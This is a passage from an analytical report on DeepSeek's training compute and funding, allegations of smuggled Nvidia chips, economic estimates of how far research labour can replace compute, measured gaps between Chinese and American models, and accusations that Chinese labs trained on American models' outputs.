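DeepSeek's later models needed more compute. V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. At the speed of V3's run, that would take 8.2 million H800-hours, which would cost $16 million at $2 an hour. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would need five and a half months to do it. Lambert considers it very risky to tie up a lab's best chips on one model for several months, so DeepSeek probably used a larger or faster cluster for V4.

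Until 2026 High-Flyer paid for all this. In June DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in its first outside funding round. The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* reports that Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself. In October the company raised about 100 billion yuan more, with the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the largest investors, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and carried by The Straits Times as *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* adds that state-backed institutions took part.

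DeepSeek is spending some of this money on chips. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding* reports that it plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's best accelerators at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is 78 times as many chips as it used to train V3, though they are of a different kind. The data centre is still under construction. The article also says DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares in early 2027. The prospectus would disclose its research spending for the first time.

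### Allegations of smuggled chips

Until October 2023 Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle chips, because they could legally buy H800s. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before then, but industry sources told its analysts that smugglers were moving H100s in bulk by early 2024. That summer journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which showed evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. This is good evidence that banned chips reached China, but it does not show that DeepSeek bought any.

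SemiAnalysis's count of 10,000 H100s is a more direct allegation, since no Chinese company could legally buy that chip. Some Chinese media also claimed that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s, which contradicts the company's published account. V3's design works around slow links between chips, which supports DeepSeek's statement that it trained the model on H800s. CSIS accepts that statement for V3 but points out that it does not show what other chips DeepSeek had, and that a company holding H100s would have reason to hide them.

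US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. When DeepSeek published R1's cost that September, it acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s. Nvidia confirmed that the H800s used for R1 had arrived before US restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Those restrictions must be the October 2023 rule, the first to bar the H800.

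Later allegations concerned Blackwell, the chip generation after Hopper. Citing unnamed sources, The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of the scheme the article described. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips.

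Both sides of this dispute have a stake in it, since US officials were defending the controls and Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China. Nvidia knows which chips it shipped, but may not know who bought them second-hand. No accuser has published shipping records, photographs or other documents that would let outsiders test the claims about DeepSeek.

### Rented data centres abroad

Chinese companies could also use banned chips without importing them, by renting time on them in data centres abroad. US rules did not generally forbid this until the remote access rule of November 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres to use Nvidia's chips. It described DeepSeek as an exception that trained in China on chips it had stockpiled before the ban.

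The US official who spoke to Reuters in June 2025 gave a different account, saying that DeepSeek had tried to obtain chips through shell companies in South-East Asia and was seeking remote access to data centres there. The official would not say whether either effort had succeeded.

A count of chips inside China leaves out those that Chinese labs rent abroad. This omission matters most for ByteDance and Alibaba, and less for DeepSeek, which mostly runs its own data centres.

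### Disclosed, estimated and alleged figures

The table lists the main figures, what each covers and how well it has been confirmed. Dollar amounts for GPU-hours assume $2 an hour.

| Figure | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | V3's final training run | Disclosed by DeepSeek, at an assumed rent |
| $294,000 | Reinforcement learning and training examples for R1-Zero and R1, without the base model | Disclosed by DeepSeek, at an assumed rent |
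| 2,048 H800s | Chips that trained V3 | Disclosed by DeepSeek |
| More than 10,000 A100s | High-Flyer's stock by mid-2022 | Press report; DeepSeek has confirmed owning A100s but not how many |
| About 750,000 GPU-hours ($1.5 million) | Published experiments behind V3's methods | Estimated from DeepSeek's papers |
| $11 million to $22 million | All experiments behind V3's pre-training | Estimated by Interconnects from normal practice |
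| About $500 million | One year of DeepSeek's operations | Estimated by Interconnects |
| About 50,000 Hopper chips | DeepSeek's and High-Flyer's shared stock in January 2025 | Estimated by Patel and colleagues |
| $1.6 billion, or $1.3 billion in another version | DeepSeek's and High-Flyer's spending on servers | Estimated by Patel and colleagues |
| 10,000 H100s; "large volumes" of H100s | Chips that no Chinese company could legally buy | Alleged by SemiAnalysis and US officials; Nvidia says DeepSeek used H800s |
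| $16 million | V4-Pro's pre-training | Estimated from its size and training text, at V3's speed |
| About $180 million | MiniMax's research and development, January to September 2025 | Disclosed in its listing documents |
| Over ten to one | Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 against MiniMax's and Zhipu's combined | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| About 100 billion yuan | Money DeepSeek raised in October 2026 | Reported from unnamed sources |
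| At least 160,000 Huawei chips | DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia | Reported plan |

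## Statistical studies of labour and compute

Economists have tried to estimate how much compute a larger or better team could replace, which GPU-hour counts alone do not show, by comparing several labs over several years. Most of them wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up AI progress without more chips. The same estimate would show how far Chinese researchers can make up for chips their labs cannot buy.

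### Replacing compute with labour

A production function turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The one economists use most for this question has two inputs, experiment compute K and research labour L:

output = [a · K^r + (1 − a) · L^r]^(1/r)

Here *a* is the weight of compute, and *r* determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *r*). Economists call the inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

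Suppose labour and experiment compute have equal weight and both start at 1, so output is also 1. If a lab then loses nine tenths of its experiment compute, the labour L it needs to keep output at 1 satisfies 0.5 · 0.1^r + 0.5 · L^r = 1. At an elasticity of 2.6, r is 0.615 and 0.1^r is 0.24, so L^r must be 1.76 and L about 2.5.

| Elasticity | Labour that makes up for a tenfold cut in compute |
|---|---|
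| 2.6 | 2.5 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much |
| 0.89 | 24 times as much |
| 0.7 | No amount; output stays below about half |
| Near 0 | No amount; output falls to a tenth |

If labour and compute have equal weights, no amount of labour can make up for the compute shortfall once the elasticity of substitution between them drops below about 0.77. Small differences in elasticity around 1 therefore matter more than large differences above 2.

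Before anyone had estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research, people in the debate used estimates from elsewhere. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, unlimited labour could speed up software progress only about sixfold. However, factories may be a poor guide to AI labs. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, notes that the AI Futures Project's forecasters assume an elasticity close to 1.

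### Four labs and two opposite answers

The first estimate for AI labs came from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They reasoned that a lab trying to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of compute:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Here σ is the elasticity, *w* the wage and *p* the price of a unit of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a lab with an elasticity of 2.6 will use six times as much compute per researcher, while a lab with an elasticity of zero will use the same amount per researcher as before.

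The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. This gives 25 observations, although the number reported for the main regressions is 27. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from company accounts where these exist and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. Compute prices are the rental rates of the chips each lab was probably using.

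No lab publishes its experiment compute over time, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. They took each lab's training compute from Epoch AI's estimates.

Their first specification uses experiment compute as it stands and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour easily replaces compute. The second assumes that what researchers need is experiments close in size to the lab's largest training run. It replaces K with

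E = x · K / T

where T is the compute of the lab's frontier training and *x* measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If they can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, *x* is 1,000. This specification gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that no amount of extra labour makes up for missing experiments.

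The two answers differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. If the price of a FLOP halves while frontier runs grow fourfold, for example, a full-size run costs twice as much. Over the study period, labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute relative to wages. The first specification uses the falling price of compute, so this shift suggests that compute was replacing labour. The second uses the rising price of experiments, so the same shift suggests that labs could not do without them.

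Whitfill and Wu also varied the data. The labour column converts each result with the equal weights used above.

| Data | Elasticity, raw compute | Labour needed after a tenfold cut | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | 2.5 times | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | 3.7 times | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | 2.5 times | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | 2.6 times | −0.01 |
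| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 2.4 times | 0.13 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | 24 times | −0.13 |

The paper describes all these results as qualitatively similar, but the last row is an exception. Pricing compute differently moved the first estimate from well above 1 to slightly below it and raised the labour needed about tenfold.

The second specification has a more basic weakness. If experiment compute is always a third of training compute, one of the two inputs, K/T, is the same for every lab in every year. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why it seems to fit so well, accounting for 98 per cent of the variation. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed over time. The ratio is uncertain even for OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham,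 Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 per cent of the company's research compute went to final training runs, which would make experiment compute nine times the final runs instead of a third. The two ratios may count different things, and a wrong ratio would not matter as long as it stayed constant.

### What a handful of firms can identify

Headcount, wages and training compute rose together at these labs while compute became cheaper. Most of the variation in the data therefore comes from one shared trend, which several production functions can fit. The regression also gives each lab its own baseline, so DeepSeek's two observations provide only one data point, the change from 2023 to 2024.

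Another problem with applying the equation to DeepSeek is that it assumes a lab can buy as much compute as it wants at the market price. A lab under export controls may be unable to do so, in which case the rental rate understates how scarce compute is for it.

A better study could compare how Chinese and American labs changed their mix of staff and compute after the October 2023 rule, which ended legal sales of the H800 to China without directly limiting American labs. That would require several Chinese labs with reliable figures from before and after the rule, and the panel has only one.

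Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings "inconclusive". Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish what they spend on experiments, by field and over time. Whitfill and Wu had planned randomised trials, in which researchers would randomly vary compute or labour instead of inferring its effect from prices.

Other work in 2026 has not replaced their estimates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments must grow as frontier training runs do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer economic model, cites the 2025 study but does not cover bottlenecks in experiment compute.

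The second specification nonetheless helps explain how DeepSeek could do well with less compute. Even at an elasticity of zero, a lab with a tenth of its rival's experiment compute can run as many near-frontier experiments if its frontier run is also a tenth of the size. It can also keep up if its researchers are ten times better at extrapolating from small models. DeepSeek's practice of testing ideas on models of a few billion parameters is in effect an attempt to raise *x*, which the regression assumes is constant.

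### Methods that gain from scale

How far researchers can extrapolate from small models depends on whether a method helps large models equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this with controlled training runs. They started from an estimate that language models needed 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 for the same performance, and tried to identify the inventions behind the gain.

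Researchers changed one component at a time in small models, such as the optimiser, the position encoding or the normalisation. Most changes brought a compute-equivalent gain below 2. Together, the tested improvements brought a gain of 7.9 relative to an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7, so combining the results of separate ablations can greatly overstate their joint benefit.

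The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. In an earlier version of the results, it rose from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The team extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their benchmark for 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to transformers.

The other large gain came from a change in how labs divide extra compute between bigger models and more text. OpenAI researchers had advised in 2020 that most of it should go to bigger models. DeepMind found in 2022, in its work on the Chinchilla model, that parameters and training tokens should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated a 3.7-fold gain from following DeepMind's advice. All the improvements that did not depend on scale contributed 2.6-fold:

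352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Gains multiply, so the team compared them on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total. The earlier version, which MIT FutureTech summarised, extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 FLOP and put the two changes' share at 91 per cent.

The study's weak point is its extrapolation. According to a newsletter post from Epoch AI, the runs used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the result depends on extending a trend across about five orders of magnitude. The study also, according to the post, leaves out better training data and post-training, which may account for much of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes kept a majority share when they varied the measured difference in scaling by 25 per cent. That check allows for errors in measuring the trend, but not for the possibility that the trend changes at larger sizes.

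If the result holds, a lab limited to small runs gets less benefit from the methods that matter most and may not recognise them. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the study's rates of progress as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, or about 3.4-fold and 16-fold over three years. Later researchers traced the error in OpenAI's 2020 advice partly to its reliance on small models, which shows how small tests can mislead.

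DeepSeek was never limited to small runs in this sense. One of its 2-billion-parameter models for testing fine-grained experts used about 180 times as much compute as the largest runs in the MIT study, and V3's final run was larger than any the MIT team extrapolated to. Both scale-dependent changes were public before Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, so the company did not have to discover them. The study ends in 2023 and includes no training runs of mixture-of-experts models, for which it uses a constant twofold gain from other papers. It therefore provides little evidence about the methods DeepSeek introduced.

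Small training runs can sometimes reveal methods that bring large gains at scale. The transformer is the study's main example of a method that benefits from scale, yet the base model in the 2017 paper took only about 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, or three hours on one H800 at the per-GPU speed of V3's training run. It translated English into German better than the best competing system, which took more than 20 times as much compute to train.

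### Sorting DeepSeek's methods by scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago, also makes that comparison. It divides methods into compute-independent ones, such as rotary position encoding, which help at every model size, and compute-dependent ones, which bring most of their benefit in large models. The team puts the transformer, sparse attention, mixture of experts and multi-query attention in the second group.

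To test the division, they trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. The table gives the compute-equivalent gains.

| Method | Class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Three independent methods together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
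| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The results match the classes only loosely. The combined gain from the supposedly independent methods roughly halved when the model doubled in size. The last two figures in the final column also conflict with the losses the paper reports. In the larger model, both kinds of attention reached a lower loss than the baseline within the same number of steps, which is a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition.

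Sanderson and colleagues did not train a mixture-of-experts model, so they relied on published results to classify the method as compute-dependent. DeepSeek's ablations fit this classification poorly, because they already showed a clear benefit from experts in models with 2 billion parameters. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, nevertheless says in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3 were compute-dependent. He concludes that export controls will slow progress by making such breakthroughs harder to find and validate, but will probably not stop it.

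### DeepSeek-V3 against Llama 3.1

The team's main evidence of progress under hardware limits is that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 11 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3 and performed comparably or worse. Estimating the FLOP of both runs with the usual rule of thumb shows where the difference comes from.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | H800 | H100 |
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million |
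| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Total FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| FLOP per second for each chip | 327 trillion | 341 trillion |

In practice, DeepSeek's H800s and Meta's H100s worked at almost the same speed, although Josephson calls the H100s more powerful, so GPU-hours are a fair measure of computation. Nearly all of the elevenfold gap comes from the difference in active parameters. FP8 arithmetic did not make DeepSeek's chips faster than Meta's, probably because a mixture-of-experts model spends more time exchanging data and the H800's links were slow.

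The comparison is a less fair measure of what DeepSeek's inventions achieved. Meta had chosen a conventional dense design to keep training stable, so Llama was a compute-heavy baseline even by the standards of 2024. DeepSeek's own tests against dense models imply that mixture of experts gives a gain of only 2.5 to 3.5 times. The remaining factor of three to five must come from training data, other design changes and five months of general progress. Small differences in benchmark scores can also correspond to large differences in compute, so a rough match in quality gives only a rough estimate of the gain. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that other improvements confound the comparison, yet they use 11 as the upper end of their estimate for mixture of experts. Their other estimate, a sevenfold speedup that Google measured in 2021 at equal computation per token, is better controlled.

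They also suggest that V3 shows models could keep improving if compute stopped growing. The evidence is weak, because V3's final run used ten times the compute of GPT-3's and drew on methods other labs had developed on their own chips. V3 does show that a lab with about 2,000 restricted chips could match a model Meta had trained with far more computation.

### How far Chinese models lag

Comparing finished models avoids the problem of hidden budgets, because anyone can test what a lab has released. Several organisations measured the gap between Chinese and American models in 2026 and got different results.

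In spring, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, at the level of GPT-5, and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts this with the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, which showed a roughly constant gap, and suggests that CAISI has a political agenda. DeepSeek had presented V4-Pro as roughly equal to the newest American models, but it scored lower on CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's report had suggested. This is a reason to take the tests seriously despite the agency's interest in the result.

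In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the closed frontier models, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The study covered only cybersecurity tasks, one of the areas where CAISI had found V4-Pro weakest.

By October, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a gap of 3 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May (Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). This gap cannot be converted into a time lag, because models' scores bunch together as a test gets easier for them.

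Newer measurements suggest otherwise. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November, cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months, and other estimates that Chinese models were up to nine months behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Part of that gap comes from recent changes to Artificial Analysis's tests, which lowered the Chinese models' relative position.

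Months of lag convert into a rough shortage of compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, and Epoch AI's older estimate puts algorithmic progress at about threefold. Together they multiply effective compute about 12-fold a year. If effective compute alone determined quality, a lag would correspond to

shortage = 12^(months of lag / 12)

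A four-month lag would imply a 2.3-fold shortage of compute, and an eight-month lag a 5.2-fold shortage. The second figure is close to the five-to-one ratio of American to Chinese computing capacity that Pilz and colleagues found. Chinese labs could therefore lag by about eight months with methods no better than those of their American rivals.

The conversion is very sensitive to the rate of progress. The Epoch AI post gives a rough guess that software improves about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold, an eight-month lag would correspond to a 12-fold shortage. Chinese labs with a fifth of the compute would then be doing worse than expected for their compute, while labs with a twentieth would be doing better. Followers can also shorten the lag without inventing anything themselves, by copying published methods or training on a leader's outputs.

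## Training on the outputs of American models

A lab that trains its model on a stronger model's answers benefits from compute that another company paid for. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government have accused DeepSeek and other Chinese labs of doing this with American models on a large scale. If they are right, some of these labs' apparent efficiency came from American companies' compute, and the GPU-hours they publish leave out part of the computation behind their models.

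AI researchers call the technique distillation. In the strict sense, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token, by minimising

loss = −Σ_x T(x) · log S(x)

where T(x) and S(x) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token x. A customer who buys answers from a commercial model usually gets only the text. The student can then learn only from the token y that the teacher actually wrote:

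loss = −log S(y)

Training on another model's outputs uses the same loss as ordinary training on text, and Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for it. Because the loss is the same, accusations of this practice are hard to check from outside. A finished model's architecture and training software don't show where its training text came from.

### What the student saves

DeepSeek's distillation of its own R1 model shows how cheap the step can be. It used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. For a dense student with 32 billion parameters, one pass over them takes

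6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

At the speed of V3's training run, training on those 4 billion tokens would take about 650 H800-hours. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 101,000 because the model had to find good solutions by trial and error, whereas a student model starts from solutions that its teacher has already found. The student still needs a pre-trained base model, though, and V3's pre-training used about 3,700 times as many tokens.

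A stronger model can also write new practice tasks, remove errors from training text and grade a student model's answers during reinforcement learning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Grading matters most for work that no simple program can check, such as moving a large codebase to another programming language. A lab that uses another lab's model as a grader does not have to train its own.

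### The accusations

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). That year David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, claimed that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Newsday. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI made the accusation in a memo to the US House Select Committee on China, which described DeepSeek's conduct as an ongoing effort to "free-ride" on American labs.

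Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms of service. The table's token estimate, based on a method from Nathan Lambert, works out to about 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Lab | Exchanges alleged | Estimated tokens | Main skills targeted |
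|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic says it identified each lab with high confidence from request records, and traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. It also says that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

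DeepSeek accounts for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges Anthropic alleges. Its share of the extracted tokens comes to less than the 6.4 billion that CNAS assumes were used to fine-tune R1, and less than Epoch AI's lower figure of 4 billion. CNAS argues that, even divided among the three labs, the extracted tokens would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". An equal split would give each lab 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times CNAS's figure for R1, but Anthropic's counts for the three labs are far from equal. On this evidence, the case that distillation contributed a great deal is much stronger for MiniMax than for DeepSeek, though DeepSeek may have collected more than Anthropic detected, or collected it from other companies.

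In a White House memo of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, also accused mostly China-based groups of extracting capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios argued that these groups could release products that seem to match American ones on "select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International. Finance.ua's *США обвинили DeepSeek, Alibaba и еще четыре компании в копировании американских ИИ-моделей* reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba as well in June.

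The National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, another Chinese start-up, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core" of the firms' development strategy.

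Caixin Global (2026) adds that the agencies accused DeepSeek of using distilled data in R1 and concluded that its claim to have trained the model with little compute was false. That conclusion doesn't follow, because DeepSeek reported the GPU-hours of its own runs, and those could be accurate whatever text the model learned from. If the accusation is true, though, the GPU-hours don't cover everything R1 needed.

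On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It had found related activity across more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group of them to people linked to Moonshot. The Information then reported, from anonymous sources, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for Kimi K3.1 Pro and an October update of V4.1-Flash. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* stresses that nobody has published technical records to support this.

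### Denials and published examples

DeepSeek has said that it did not intentionally use synthetic data generated by OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. The word "intentionally" leaves room for accidental use, since text collected from the web now includes many chatbot answers. As reported, the statement covers only OpenAI, so it does not address Anthropic's accusation.

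Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, but declined to comment on the September advisory. After US officials accused it over Kimi K3 in July, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the claim and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Those innovations are real, but they don't rule out distillation, because a lab can design a new form of attention and also train on a rival's answers.

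China's government has responded more forcefully than the companies. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander", according to Lawfare. In September its commerce ministry called the advisory "groundless". Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, report the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. American labs do commonly use distillation, but most apply it to their own models or with permission, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models.

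Chinese researchers' publications are better evidence of the practice than either side's statements. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, and The Straits Times published its findings in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

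The papers describe small or specialised projects, so they cannot confirm the volumes that the American companies allege. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

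### How much it could save

Epoch AI made the most careful public estimate in April 2026, starting from the smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. R1 has 37 billion active parameters and scored 79.8 on AIME, 97.3 on MATH and 71.5 on GPQA. Three of the students scored as follows:

| Student | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
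| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The saving from distillation depends heavily on the test. The smallest student, with about a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters, scored 86 per cent as high as R1 on MATH but only 36 per cent as high on AIME. It learned little on GPQA, where guessing scores 25 per cent. Epoch AI estimated that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score by several times on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but distrusted the result because the two estimates were so far apart.

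Epoch AI looked for distilled models that kept their abilities across many tests. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. The first comparison is in training tokens and the second in parameters, so they are hard to combine into a single figure for compute. From this limited evidence, Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that distillation can make a lab's compute go several times further, but not ten times.

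Epoch AI attaches four caveats to the guess:

- Small students absorb less. It would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of skills.
- Distilled models may do well on the benchmarks they were tuned for and worse elsewhere, especially at recalling facts.
- The leading labs can keep their best models to themselves or to selected customers.
- Learning to reason in many settings usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, so a lab still has to build and run that training itself.

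Even a threefold gain from distillation would matter, because it would go mainly to the lab that is behind. A published method such as latent attention can help all labs equally, whereas the leader has much less to learn from a weaker model's answers. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year and alone determines quality, a threefold gain is worth about five months, so a lab now eight months behind would be about thirteen months behind without it. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that distillation could affect the measured lag as much as any architectural method.

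The third caveat has become more relevant since April. Anthropic said its newer safeguards had cut the data that distillers collect by about 90 to 99 per cent, according to IBTimes UK. If Chinese labs depended on Claude's answers, their progress should have slowed. But the anonymous sources behind the Astra allegations say the labs turned to OpenAI instead, so even if both accounts are true, the labs' progress is not a clean test of that dependence.

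### Scores and architecture

Distillation could explain part of the quality of Chinese models after post-training, especially in mathematics and coding, where a teacher model's worked answers are easy to collect and check. It could also explain part of the compute gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B that V3's mixture-of-experts design does not account for. However, nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much of V3's training text came from stronger models.

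The savings from latent attention, FP8 training and sparse attention come from the model's design and number formats, regardless of the text it was trained on, so another model's outputs cannot produce them.

Training on a teacher model's answers could still have hidden a loss of quality from the efficiency methods, but the ablations guard against that. In DeepSeek's tests of latent attention and FP8, both models in each pair trained on the same text, including any borrowed answers, so the method was the main difference between them. Other researchers have also tested latent attention and sparse attention in their own models. The dates also suggest that DeepSeek's methods did not depend on borrowed answers, since it published its expert design, GRPO and latent attention between January and May 2024, before the earliest date in the US advisory. V4's on-policy distillation is not borrowing,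 because its teachers were DeepSeek's own specialist models.

According to DeepSeek, R1-Zero learned from its own answers, and fixed rules scored them. If so, an American model could have contributed only to the base model's training text or to the questions. In congressional testimony in April 2026, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, called R1 the first highly publicised distillation attack and noted that DeepSeek's paper described using external data. But almost every language model learns from external data, so that description does not show that an American model wrote any of it.

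Anthropic, which supports export controls, also argues that distillation makes them more necessary, because extracting answers at scale requires advanced chips. This argument is weak for the imitation itself. MiniMax's M2 has about 10 billion active parameters, so one training pass over the 130 to 325 billion tokens in the table would take 7,000 to 17,000 H800-hours, or at most a day and a half on the 512 chips that MiniMax used for M1's reinforcement learning. The argument is stronger for pre-training a base model and running reinforcement learning, which need far more chips.

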